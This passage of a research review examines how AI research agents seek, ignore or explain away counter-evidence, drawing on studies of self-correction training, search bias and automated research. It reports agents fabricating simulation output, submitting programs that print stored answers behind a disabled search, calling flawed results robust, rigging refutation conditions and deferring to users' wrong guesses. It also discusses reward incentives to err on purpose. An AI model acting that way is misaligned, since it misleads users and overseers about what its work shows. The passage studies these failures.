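Ríos-García and colleagues also had agents continue from replayed steps of an earlier run. When the task was to build a machine-learning model, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. For identifying ions and molecular structures, only a nearly complete successful run helped. Agents given all but the last step or two of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time in those two domains, compared with at least 40% in machine learning.

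This looks like confirmation bias, because the agents seldom abandoned a wrong line of reasoning that appeared to be their own. In the ion task, the cause may be simpler, because the sample is limited and the replayed steps used some of it up. The agents received examples but no advice, so the experiment cannot show whether telling them to look for counter-evidence would have helped.

### Rewarding a better second answer

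*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that training models to produce better answers did not make them correspondingly better at judging those answers, even on the same task. Training models to judge their answers, however, did make them better at solving problems. Small models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained only to judge, solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and with much shorter reasoning.

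*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at Google DeepMind to train self-correction directly. The model answered a problem, was told that there might be an error, and answered again. It was not told whether its first answer was right.

The researchers first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of its own successful corrections, but the model still changed many right answers to wrong ones on its second attempt. When they used another set of corrections and added examples of right answers left alone, the model stopped changing its answers altogether. Fine-tuning on examples failed here, but it later taught Qwen3 models to test number rules better.

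They then turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The obvious reward, one point for each right answer, does not teach correction, because a model can earn full marks by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Training tended to produce this behavior. If the second answer makes only cosmetic changes, the model's self-criticism is superficial.

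Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, discourages this in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model, so it can improve only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Repeating an answer earns no bonus, correcting a mistake earns α, and spoiling a right answer costs α. The researchers tested the result on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems:

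| Training of Gemini 1.5 Flash | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Fine-tuning on its own corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on one answer | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

SCoRe training took the model's second answer from 11.2 points worse than its first to 4.4 points better. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% afterwards. The share of problems on which the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On a stricter comparison, SCoRe's final score was 2.6 points higher than the first-answer score after ordinary reinforcement learning, a difference of 13 problems out of 500. SCoRe did better on programming. After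 training, Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 52.4% on its first answer to 64.6% on its second, compared with 53.7% to 56.7% before training.

The bonus also gives the model a reason to get its first answer wrong on purpose. If α is 2, a model that is right both times earns two points in total, but one that is wrong and then right earns three. There is little sign that this happened. First-answer accuracy improved in mathematics and fell by only 1.3 percentage points in programming. Kumar and colleagues also penalised the model for moving far from its original behaviour, which may have prevented the problem.

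After SCoRe training, the model still received an instruction to look for an error before its second answer, so the habit was not fully spontaneous. Kumar and colleagues trained it for only one round of correction, so they could not say whether more rounds would help.

### Rewarding an accurate assessment of one's own work

SCoRe's reward depends only on whether the answers are right, so a model can earn it with faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) worked on mathematical proofs, which are judged by their reasoning. They first trained a verifier, a model that lists the faults in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs.

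But a verifier could give a bad proof the right score and invent the faults. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a verifier that invented faults could get no reward even when its score was right. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. Those ratings came from the meta-verifier, so the rise may partly show that the verifier had learned to write criticisms the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than to invent fewer faults.

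The model that wrote the proofs had a different fault. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward to

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score is 1 minus the gap between the model's own score and the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the model's comments. If the meta-verifier gives full marks, the rewards are:

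| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model earns nothing if it claims that a worthless proof is good, and 0.24 if it admits that the proof is worthless. If it underrates a good proof, it loses 0.24. Unlike SCoRe's bonus, this reward gives the model no reason to do bad work and correct it later, because a good proof with an accurate assessment always earns the most. A vague objection, such as "the proof may lack rigour", should earn little because the meta-verifier checks for a real fault.

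The trained model could then revise a proof until it found no more faults or ran out of attempts. Its proofs of problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad improved substantially with more rounds of revision, although the researchers' own verifier scored them. Human experts judged that the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. These contest results took a great deal of computation, because the model started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

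The model usually identified the real faults in its proofs when it did not fully solve a problem. It did so without outside information, which is strong evidence that training can produce useful self-criticism, at least in mathematics. The evidence that this particular reward produced the self-criticism is weaker, because Shao and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained without the self-assessment term.

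*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) builds on this method, using a meta-verifier to train a 35-billion-parameter verifier that accepts a proof only if eight separate checks find it correct. This verifier outscored GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. If the checks were independent and each had a 30% chance of finding a subtle error, the eight together would catch it 94% of the time. But if each also had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a fault in a correct proof, the eight together would reject 34% of correct proofs. Repeated checking therefore depends on training the model not to report faults that don't exist. *FABSVer* (2026), another method for mathematics, reports that models go through an early "free-riding" stage before a stage of "forced learning", so a reward for checking may not teach the skill at first.

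All these methods need a reliable judge during training. Mathematics has answer keys and experts who can mark proofs, but a scientist studying a new material has neither. Ríos-García and colleagues suggest training agents in simulated laboratories like theirs, where the answer is built into the software and hidden from the agent, and rewarding the reasoning as well as the result. If the judge rewarded any sequence of hypothesis, test and revision, a model could earn the reward by proposing a silly hypothesis and then abandoning it. The judge would have to check whether the evidence justified the revision, much as the meta-verifier checks whether a fault exists.

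### Updating when asked and updating unasked

Models may already be better at revising beliefs than the study of scientific agents suggests. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models can apply Bayes' rule to a series of experimental results. In its game, ProteinWorld, a model has up to six experiments to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. It receives the starting probability of each class and the distributions that determine how likely each result is. After each experiment, it has to state its posterior, the updated probability of every class.

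After several experiments, all five models tested without reasoning gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal agent did. With reasoning on, the three models that supported it (Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B and two versions of Gemma 4) came close to the exact answer on the simple version of the game, and most of their remaining errors were in arithmetic.

In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so the model has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the need for a simulation, but with no way to run code, it reported made-up output as though it had run one. When it could run Python, it roughly matched the ideal agent. Filbry and colleagues conclude that modern reasoning models may no longer need strict scaffolds that do most of the updating for them.

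The ProteinWorld result contradicts the findings about scientific agents less directly than it seems to. ProteinWorld gives the model the list of hypotheses, their starting probabilities and the likelihood of each result, and prompts it to update every time. An agent trying to identify a molecule has to think of the hypotheses itself, notice that a result bears on one of them, and judge how likely that result would be if the hypothesis were true, all without being prompted to reconsider. It can fail at any of these steps even if it is excellent at the arithmetic.

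Rationalisation usually happens when the model judges likelihoods. In the hospital example, a fall in infections that begins before the hand-washing policy is unlikely if the policy caused it, so the early start should sharply lower the probability of that explanation. But if the model assumes that staff were already preparing, it will judge the early start to be nearly as likely under its hypothesis as under any other. Bayes' rule, even applied correctly, will then barely lower the probability.

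Filbry and colleagues used both ProteinWorld and a version of Twenty Questions, in which the model thinks of possible animals and judges for itself how well each answer fits them. Reasoning helped all three models in both tasks, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions in the animal game. But the ideal posterior in that game is calculated from the model's own likelihoods, so a model that consistently skewed them towards the animal it favoured could still score well. ProteinWorld prevents this by fixing the likelihoods.

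When Filbry and colleagues asked models about related events in separate conversations, the models usually gave inconsistent probabilities. Within one conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro did so in only 10% of cases. An agent that works across many sessions therefore probably needs a written record of its beliefs, and Filbry and colleagues recommend that scaffolds keep one.

The two studies also used different models, so the difference in their results may be due as much to newer models as to asking for probabilities. Separating the two causes would require running the same agents on the same laboratory tasks and asking half of them for probabilities after every result. Takahara and Mizoguchi's registry came close to this, but their comparison agents had no tool for recording a change of mind. If asking turned out to be enough, a scaffold could do the asking, and training would matter mainly for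 judging how likely each result was in the first place.

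## Whether research agents look for opposing evidence or explain it away

The scientific agents obtained evidence but left it unused in 68% of their traces. An agent with a search engine can fail earlier, by never searching for evidence against its hypothesis.

To tell whether an agent failed to look for opposing evidence or found it and explained it away, an experimenter has to know what evidence was available. For *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Yanru Xiao and Yingwei Yu of Amazon Web Services generated 1,000 small worlds, each a set of 19 to 29 very short documents about invented people and events. No model could answer from memory, and the researchers knew which answer each document supported. They used 200 of the worlds to test what happens when a user suggests a wrong answer.

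### One question from search to answer

In one of these worlds, the question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time name Dagny Vantiel, three later records attribute the work to Maren Corvane, and the remaining documents are irrelevant. The right answer is Vantiel, and an agent that reads both sides has good reason to choose it, because first-hand records are better evidence than later ones.

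The agent has two tools. One is a keyword search that returns up to three documents, each with a title and a snippet of about nine words. The other opens a document in full. The agent must answer after using the tools eight times.

Each agent was given several versions of the question. In one, the user just asked it. In another, the user added, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and asked the agent to check. This addition contains no evidence about the Tables, so a good researcher would reach the same answer either way.

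An agent could go wrong by searching for "Maren Corvane Tannerholt Meridian Tables". The later records contain all those words, so they would probably fill the results, and the agent would conclude that Corvane was the author. But those records exist whether or not Corvane wrote the Tables, so finding them is only weak evidence that the user is right.

Xiao and Yu recorded whether any document naming the right author appeared in the agent's search results, whether the agent opened one, and what it finally answered. Language models from a different family graded the answers. The researchers ran ten models but left Claude Fable 5 out of this comparison because it returned many empty responses, twice as many without the user's suggestion as with it.

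### Where the opposing evidence was lost

In the table, the arrows run from the version with no suggestion to the version with the wrong suggestion. An opposing document is one that supports the right author. The last column covers only runs in which the agent had opened an opposing document.

| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Opposing document in results | Opposing document opened | Wrong author chosen after opening it |
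|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
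| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% → 0% |

The two OpenAI models mostly failed to retrieve the opposing documents. Without a suggestion from the user, Luna put the wrong author's name in 14% of its queries and Sol in 15%. After the user had mentioned that name, the rates rose to 79% for Luna and 68% for Sol. Both models handled opposing documents well when they found them. Sol opened one in 66 of the 200 runs in which the user had suggested the wrong author, and it never chose that author afterwards.

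This may come from the user's wording rather than a preference for agreeable evidence. A user who asks about Corvane invites a search for Corvane, and the search tool matches words, so it returns documents that contain the name. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they cannot separate a biased search from one that merely repeats the user's words. The difference matters for the remedy, because a search engine that matched meanings might have returned the first-hand records for the same query.

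Opposing documents appeared in Qwen3-Next's search results about two-thirds of the time, but it often did not open them. When one appeared, the model opened it in 77% of runs without the suggestion and 39% with it. Search snippets can show which author a document names, so Qwen3-Next may have noticed Vantiel's name and still not opened the document.

When the user suggested a wrong author, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 found the opposing documents nearly as often as they did without a suggestion and usually opened them, but they still chose the wrong author more often. MiniMax chose the author the user suggested in 45% of the 135 runs in which it had read evidence for the right one. Some of that is ordinary error, since it also chose the wrong author in 23% of such runs without a suggestion. The two percentages come from slightly different sets of worlds because the suggestion affects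 which documents an agent opens.

These three models come closest to explaining evidence away, but the study counted their actions and answers without analysing their reasons. An agent that rejects a first-hand record in favour of a later one may be inventing an excuse, or it may not see why the first-hand record deserves more trust, which would be poor judgement rather than rationalisation.

Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detected loss of accuracy. The data rule out a change of more than five points in either direction for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, and narrowly fail to do so for Sonnet 5. The suggestion slightly affected Opus 5's searches, which named the user's author in 29% of queries instead of 16%, but this did no harm because Opus 5 found the opposing documents as often as before. General ability does not seem to explain the difference between models, since Sol, the stronger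 of the two GPT-5.6 models tested, lost almost as much accuracy as Luna.

### What an instruction to seek opposing evidence changed

Xiao and Yu then added one sentence to the agents' standing instructions, in runs where the user had suggested the wrong author. In one version, they told the agent to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. In the other, they told it to open and read at least one source for each candidate it had seen. They tried both versions on six of the models. The table gives changes in percentage points, relative to runs with the same wrong suggestion but no added instruction.

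| Model | Seek opposing evidence: opened | Seek opposing evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

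When told to seek opposing evidence, Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next opened more of the documents they had been missing, and their accuracy rose by nearly the same amount. Sol recovered almost all of its loss. These results support a plain one-sentence instruction better than the experiments with number triples did, because those used longer prompts that set out a procedure.

The instruction to read both sides helped less, possibly because it applies only to "each candidate answer you have seen". An agent whose searches have turned up only Corvane can comply by reading about Corvane. Qwen3-Next retrieved opposing documents eight points less often with this instruction than without it.

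GLM-5's result is harder to explain. It was already opening the opposing documents without the instruction, and adding the instruction barely changed that. Yet its accuracy rose by 30 points, more than it had fallen with the wrong suggestion. The instruction may have made it weigh more carefully what it had read. It may also have made GLM-5 more likely to choose an author. Without the instruction, GLM-5 declined to choose one in 22% of runs, and the grading gives no credit for that.

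MiniMax opened opposing documents more often and became less accurate. Its problem was how it handled evidence, so more reading was unlikely to help, but the drop in accuracy is surprising. When an agent has already settled on the right author, an instruction to search against its leading hypothesis sends it to documents that name the wrong one. Those documents easily misled MiniMax, so it may have abandoned correct answers, though the study does not test this explanation.

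Xiao and Yu call these trials exploratory. They did not test an instruction that merely urged care, so any sensible reminder might have produced some of the gain. They also tested the instructions only where the user was wrong, so an agent that always distrusts its leading hypothesis would look good.

### The user's hypothesis and the agent's own

So far the hypothesis has come from the user, and an agent might adopt it out of deference. In another version of the task, the user suggested the right author, and accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points compared with no suggestion. Luna gained the most from a correct suggestion and lost the most from a wrong one, and its accuracy was 74 points higher with the correct one. An agent that trusted its users would show this pattern even if it had no general tendency to protect hypotheses.

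In a fourth version, the agent had to state its own hypothesis before searching, which did much less harm. Changes in accuracy ranged from a six-point loss to a 9.5-point gain, and only GLM-5's gain was statistically significant.

It is tempting to conclude that the damage came from deference and that agents treat their own ideas sceptically. But the names in these worlds are invented, and an agent had no way to think of Maren Corvane before its first search. Its own hypothesis would usually have been vague, or about somebody who appeared in none of the documents, and the search results would have displaced it at once. Xiao and Yu accept that their comparison cannot separate the source of a hypothesis from its content. (How far users can push a model off its answer in conversation is a separate question.)

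A fairer test would let the agent form a wrong hypothesis from something it had read. This is closer to real research, where the first idea often comes from the first plausible document.

### How early findings steer the rest of a search

Xiao and Yu tested how much the first document influences the agent by changing only the order of the results. In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the right answer, and two name Maren Morrow. The first page of results always contained one document naming Ashdown, one naming Morrow, and one irrelevant document. The agent could use its tools three times.

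Listing the wrong candidate first made nine of the ten models choose it more often, by between 7.6 percentage points and 66, the figure for MiniMax. The tenth, Fable 5, left too many answers blank to tell. When the researchers instead gave the models all the relevant documents in full at the start, so that they didn't have to choose which to open, the order had no detectable effect on any model except Qwen3-Next, where the effect was 7.5 points. Order therefore seems to matter mainly because it affects which documents an agent reads, although the two setups also differ in other ways.

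When the search results listed the wrong candidate first, Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right candidate in only 58 of 200 runs, and it never chose the wrong candidate in those. In the other 142, it chose the wrong candidate 43% of the time, or 37% after the researchers removed some grading errors. Opus 5 withstood a user's mistaken belief, but the order of two search results misled it when it had little opportunity to read further.

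The task is a little unfair to careful agents. An agent that uses one step to search and two to read sees only one document on each side, so it has no good reason to prefer either. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of runs, which seems sensible.

Early documents can also change what an agent searches for next. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Shuyao Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in Open Deep Research, a public agent that searches repeatedly and then writes a report. (This is not the Xiao of the invented worlds.) The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, and investigated 36 debatable claims. For each claim, the researchers replaced the web with a fixed set of documents labelled as supporting or undermining it.

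Each pair of agent runs began with the same query and used the same random draws, but one run's search tool favoured supporting documents and the other's favoured opposing ones. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 64% of the 108 pairs, and the sequences of selected documents differed in 75%. The second figure is partly a result of the setup, since changing the ranking directly changes which documents an agent is likely to select. The queries are better evidence that earlier results steered the agent, because only what it had already read could have made them differ. But any change of wording counts as a different query, so the 64% does not show that the agents were narrowing their searches towards what they had already found.

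Reversing the ranking of the same set of documents had a large effect on the balance of evidence agents read. With supporting documents scored 1 and opposing documents scored −1, the average score of the first two documents an agent read shifted by 0.58. On medical questions, with four documents per run, the shift was 0.24.

Xiao and colleagues propose a way to estimate what the whole set supports from the few documents an agent reads. The idea is to give less weight to documents the agent was likely to pick anyway. If there are N documents, an agent picks K of them, and a document with score Y had probability p of being picked, then

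estimate = (1/K) × the sum of Y/(N × p) over the documents picked

Suppose five of ten documents support a claim and five oppose it, and the agent picks each supporting document with probability 15% and each opposing one with probability 5%. On average, three-quarters of the documents it reads will support the claim, so if support scores +1 and opposition −1, the expected plain average is 0.5. The formula gives each supporting document a weight of 0.67 and each opposing one a weight of 2. The expected weighted average is then 0.75 × 0.67 − 0.25 × 2, or zero, which is correct because the ten documents are evenly split.

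The full method, called CESS, starts from a prediction of every document's score and corrects it with the same weights. With two documents read per run, it cut the average error from 0.57 to 0.23, but the prediction alone, which ignores everything the agent read, had an error of 0.24. The method also needs the probability of picking each document, which the researchers could record only because they had replaced the agent's search tool.

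There is only weak evidence that agents stop searching once they have found support for their view. In another experiment with 200 medical questions, Xiao and colleagues varied whether agents decided when to stop or had to continue for ten rounds, and whether they chose their documents or received them at random. The agents used Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, and those that could decide when to stop did so after about five rounds. The researchers ran everything three times to check whether the same questions showed large effects each time. On a scale where 1 means that the effects repeat perfectly, the effect of choosing documents scored about 0.68 and the effect of stopping about 0.10. The experiment therefore cannot identify the questions on which stopping early skewed the evidence, if there were any.

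### Staying on a dead end

An agent may also keep following a line of inquiry that has stopped producing anything useful. This was hard to isolate in the ion task that Ríos-García and colleagues replayed, because the earlier steps had used up some of the sample. Xiao and Yu avoided this problem by filling the agent's history with fabricated searches that did not count against its allowance.

In one world, the researchers asked agents which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. The route to the answer goes from the event to the delegation that supplied the curator, then to her biography, and finally to Cobalt Laboratories. A tempting alternative leads through the organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and a company called Meridian Analytics, which has no connection with the curator. Some agents began with ten searches along the committee route already in their history.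 Others began with ten searches of the same length and form about unrelated documents, so the researchers could tell whether a long history was itself the problem.

They then checked whether the agent made at least one search that mainly returned documents from the productive route. Every model did when it had no history. Qwen3-Next did so in 87% of runs after the irrelevant searches but in only 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models were 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to switch after the dead end than after the irrelevant searches. MiniMax switched every time, although it was easily misled elsewhere.

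People often persist with a failing project because they have invested in it themselves. To test whether agents do the same, the researchers described identical notes either as the agent's own work or as a previous assistant's. They detected no difference in any model. The agents seem to have treated the old searches as a hint about where the answer lay. If so, restarting an agent without the history might help more than telling it to be less attached to its ideas.

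### Objections that agents raise and then dismiss

A research project leaves much more room for argument than a question whose answer is a single invented name, because the agent chooses its own method, interprets its own results and reviews its own report. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 such projects to eight agents. They built the projects from published papers in seven scientific fields and told the agents about an unresolved problem but not the papers' solution. The agents included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash, and a typical run took about 92 steps.

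In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro concluded that a hypothesis was false because no model had exceeded 85% accuracy at classifying slips in data the agent had simulated. In its discussion, it called it "plausible" that the simulated data was harder than real data, which would make the models look worse than they were. This was the right objection, and the agent had already seen evidence for it, since an earlier version of its simulation, with larger slips, had produced 100% accuracy.

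The agent then dismissed the objection by citing a pattern that its own simulation had been built to produce, a perfect score on an easy case that nobody had disputed, and a comparison between two different kinds of classifier. None of these bears on whether the simulated slips were too small, yet the agent kept its conclusion, which is rationalisation in the strict sense. The report might have reassured a reader who saw only that it considered an alternative explanation and gave three arguments against it.

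Fei and colleagues classed this case as confirmation bias, which they defined as concentrating on favourable data while ignoring failed checks and counter-evidence. They found it in 258 of the 800 runs (32%). The category therefore includes agents that never mentioned the counter-evidence, and nobody separately counted those that raised an objection and argued it away.

Much more often, agents accepted an objection and did nothing about it. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a severe flaw during its review and delivered the report without fixing it. One agent tested whether a simple model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. It reported in its abstract that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. In its review, it noted that the neural network had hardly learned anything, with a score of 0.076 when the agent knew that more than 0.6 was typical,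 and called the headline finding "uninterpretable". Retraining the network, or comparing with a simple standard forecast, would have taken little work.

Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models in the study, did something similar in a chemistry project. It reported an energy difference of 2.0 kilocalories per mole for a model of a catalyst and exactly zero for a control. In its review, it noted that the way it had set up the sampling forced the control to be zero, and that individual energies varied by about nine kilocalories per mole. It still called the 2.0 result "robust" in its conclusion.

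These objections were substantive, since either could have changed the answer if the agent had acted on it. Other reviews were superficial. MiniMax-M3 used a wrong formula to calculate how likely its study was to detect an effect, then praised that calculation in its review as the paper's strongest contribution. It named as the weakest point an interpretation that it had already hedged. In one run, GLM-5.2 left a note in place of the weakest point, saying it would be filled in later. In 40% of runs, Fei and colleagues recorded superficial reviews, in which the agent went through its checks without really criticising anything.

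All of these percentages are probably too high. Another agent, built on Claude Opus 5, labelled the runs, and its instructions were to list 25 to 40 distinct problems in most of them. If it listed too few, a program made it start again and find at least five more. It was also told to count naming a flaw without correcting it as a fault. That rule is reasonable, but a long review will nearly always name something that nobody fixed, and human scientists publish papers with limitations too. A limitation matters when the conclusion fails to account for it, as the two headline claims above plainly did.

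Experts labelled 50 of the runs and agreed fairly well with the agent. About 85% of the failures the agent reported in those runs matched failures the experts had labelled. Fei and colleagues do not give the agreement for each kind of failure, and they are less confident in the labels about an agent's review of its own work. Limits on time and computing may also have prevented some repairs.

Fei and colleagues attribute the failures to the models because the same failures recurred in all eight agents. Their design cannot establish this, because no model ran in more than one scaffold. Six ran in Claude Code, and the other two each ran in a scaffold of their own. The researchers also suggest a fix outside the model, in which software would reject a report until the agent changed either the result or the claim that its review had questioned. BlackSwan similarly blocks an action when a suspicion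 is confirmed. Nobody has tried this fix on these research tasks, and an agent might learn to admit fewer flaws if admitting one blocked its report.

### Telling a real search from a show of one

Counting the searches and objections in a transcript does not show whether they affected the answer. In one project that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent was supposed to learn the solution of an equation from examples. The accompanying notes included the exact solution, so the agent submitted a program that printed it and never read the examples. In another, the agent had to find the best way to arrange an error-correcting code for a quantum computer. The program it submitted contained a real search, but a switch that was off by default kept the search from running, and the program returned an answer stored in advance.

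Both programs would pass a check of their answers alone, but they would fail as soon as the evidence changed. The first would print the same solution even if it were given examples from a different equation, and the second would return the same arrangement even for a different pattern of errors.

The same test works on an agent's reasoning. In the hospital example, an experimenter could give the agent two versions of the monthly infection counts. In one, infections begin to fall two months before the hand-washing policy, and in the other they begin to fall the month after. If the agent credits the policy just as confidently in both cases, its conclusion did not depend on the counts, however carefully it appeared to discuss them. A simple measure is

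responsiveness = share of runs that reach a conclusion when the evidence supports it − share that reach it when the evidence has been changed to oppose it

An agent that credits or blames the policy according to the counts scores close to 100 percentage points. One that credits the policy in 90% of runs with the first kind of evidence and 85% with the second scores 5 percentage points. Ordinary accuracy would hide this difference, because both agents would score high on a test in which the policy did work.

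Xiao and Yu used a version of this test to check their worlds. Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly when they gave it the documents that led to the right answer. When they gave it only the dead-end documents, it got none of the dead-end questions right. Its correct answers therefore came from the documents, not from memory or from clues in the question.

An agent that readily changes its answers may be responding to the wrong things. MiniMax's answers changed a great deal when two search results were put in a different order, although the evidence was identical. An experimenter therefore needs to make some changes that should alter the answer, such as replacing the name in the first-hand records, and others that should not, such as reordering the results or having the user guess differently. Sonnet 4.6's answers held steady when the user guessed wrongly but not when the results were reordered, a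 difference that a single test would have missed.

A similar check applies to the refutation conditions that an agent writes down in advance. Before running the test, someone can invent a plausible result that ought to refute the hypothesis and see whether the agent's condition would register it. GLM-5.2 set out to show that research combining three technologies was still an emerging field, and said it would abandon this claim if, among other things, more than half of the papers in its collection already combined all three. The agent had followed the advice to say beforehand what would prove it wrong, but the way it had defined the collection made anything near half practically impossible. Its own search found that about 0.67% of the papers combined all three. Fei and colleagues found hypotheses protected in this way in 45% of runs.

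Changing the evidence is easiest with invented facts or an agent's own data files. A model may have good reason to reject a change to a real fact. If an experimenter edits an encyclopedia article to say that water boils at 60°C at sea level, an agent that keeps its original answer is weighing the article against everything else it has learned. The changed evidence therefore has to be something a well-informed reader would believe.

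## Whether an assigned devil's advocate does better than self-criticism

An agent that raises an objection and then argues it away acts as both critic and judge. Committees try to avoid this by making somebody else the critic. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth gives the original example in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). From 1587, the Catholic Church had a devil's advocate argue against each candidate for sainthood. It ended the traditional role in 1983, but later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her candidacy. Unlike the devil's advocate, who argued because it was his job, Hitchens believed what he was saying. Nemeth ran two experiments to test whether this difference affects listeners.

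### When listeners know the dissent is an act

Nemeth and three graduate students began the first experiment in 1998. Groups of four sat at a table divided by partitions and communicated by computer to agree on compensation for "pain and suffering" in a personal injury case. Every participant favoured a low figure, under $150,000. The messages that seemed to come from the other three people were scripted. Two of these people agreed with the participant, and the third either agreed too or argued for a much higher figure. In some groups the high figure was the third person's real opinion, and in others the experimenter had asked for someone to play devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical.

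Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then tested whether the advocate's real opinion made a difference. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice typing in prewritten objections. Some participants did not know what the devil's advocate really thought, some knew she disagreed with her own arguments, and some knew she agreed with them. Only sincere dissent, where nobody was assigned to be devil's advocate, led participants to suggest more solutions and more creative ones. A devil's advocate had no significant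 effect, even when participants knew she believed her own arguments.

Nemeth argues that people don't engage with someone playing a part as they would with a real opponent, because they can't change that person's mind. She makes the same point in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Knowing that the advocate believed her arguments did not help participants, so being asked to object seems to have been enough to spoil the effect. This counts against another possible explanation, that sincere disagreement helps because another person's different conclusion about the same case is evidence.

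Both experiments measured what people thought and proposed, not whether they reached better decisions. Other research is more favorable to the technique. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also offer a counterproposal, but they took longer. That experiment compared two kinds of assigned dissent, so it does not contradict Nemeth's finding that sincere dissent stimulates more thought than a devil's advocate does.

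Outside the laboratory, devil's advocates have to come up with their own arguments. According to the research review in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people often struggle to argue for points they don't believe, and their objections can be superficial. An assigned critic can therefore fail because the arguments are weak or because listeners discount them.

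### Three ways to give a model an opponent

Both problems could affect language models, but a developer can deal with the second one more easily than a committee can, by deleting the instruction to object before passing the objection on. The first depends on how well a model argues on demand. There are three common designs, shown here with prompts for the hospital whose infection rate fell:

| Design | Example prompt |
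|---|---|
| One model argues the other side | "You concluded that the hand-washing policy reduced infections. Argue as strongly as you can that it did not. Then decide whether to keep your conclusion." |
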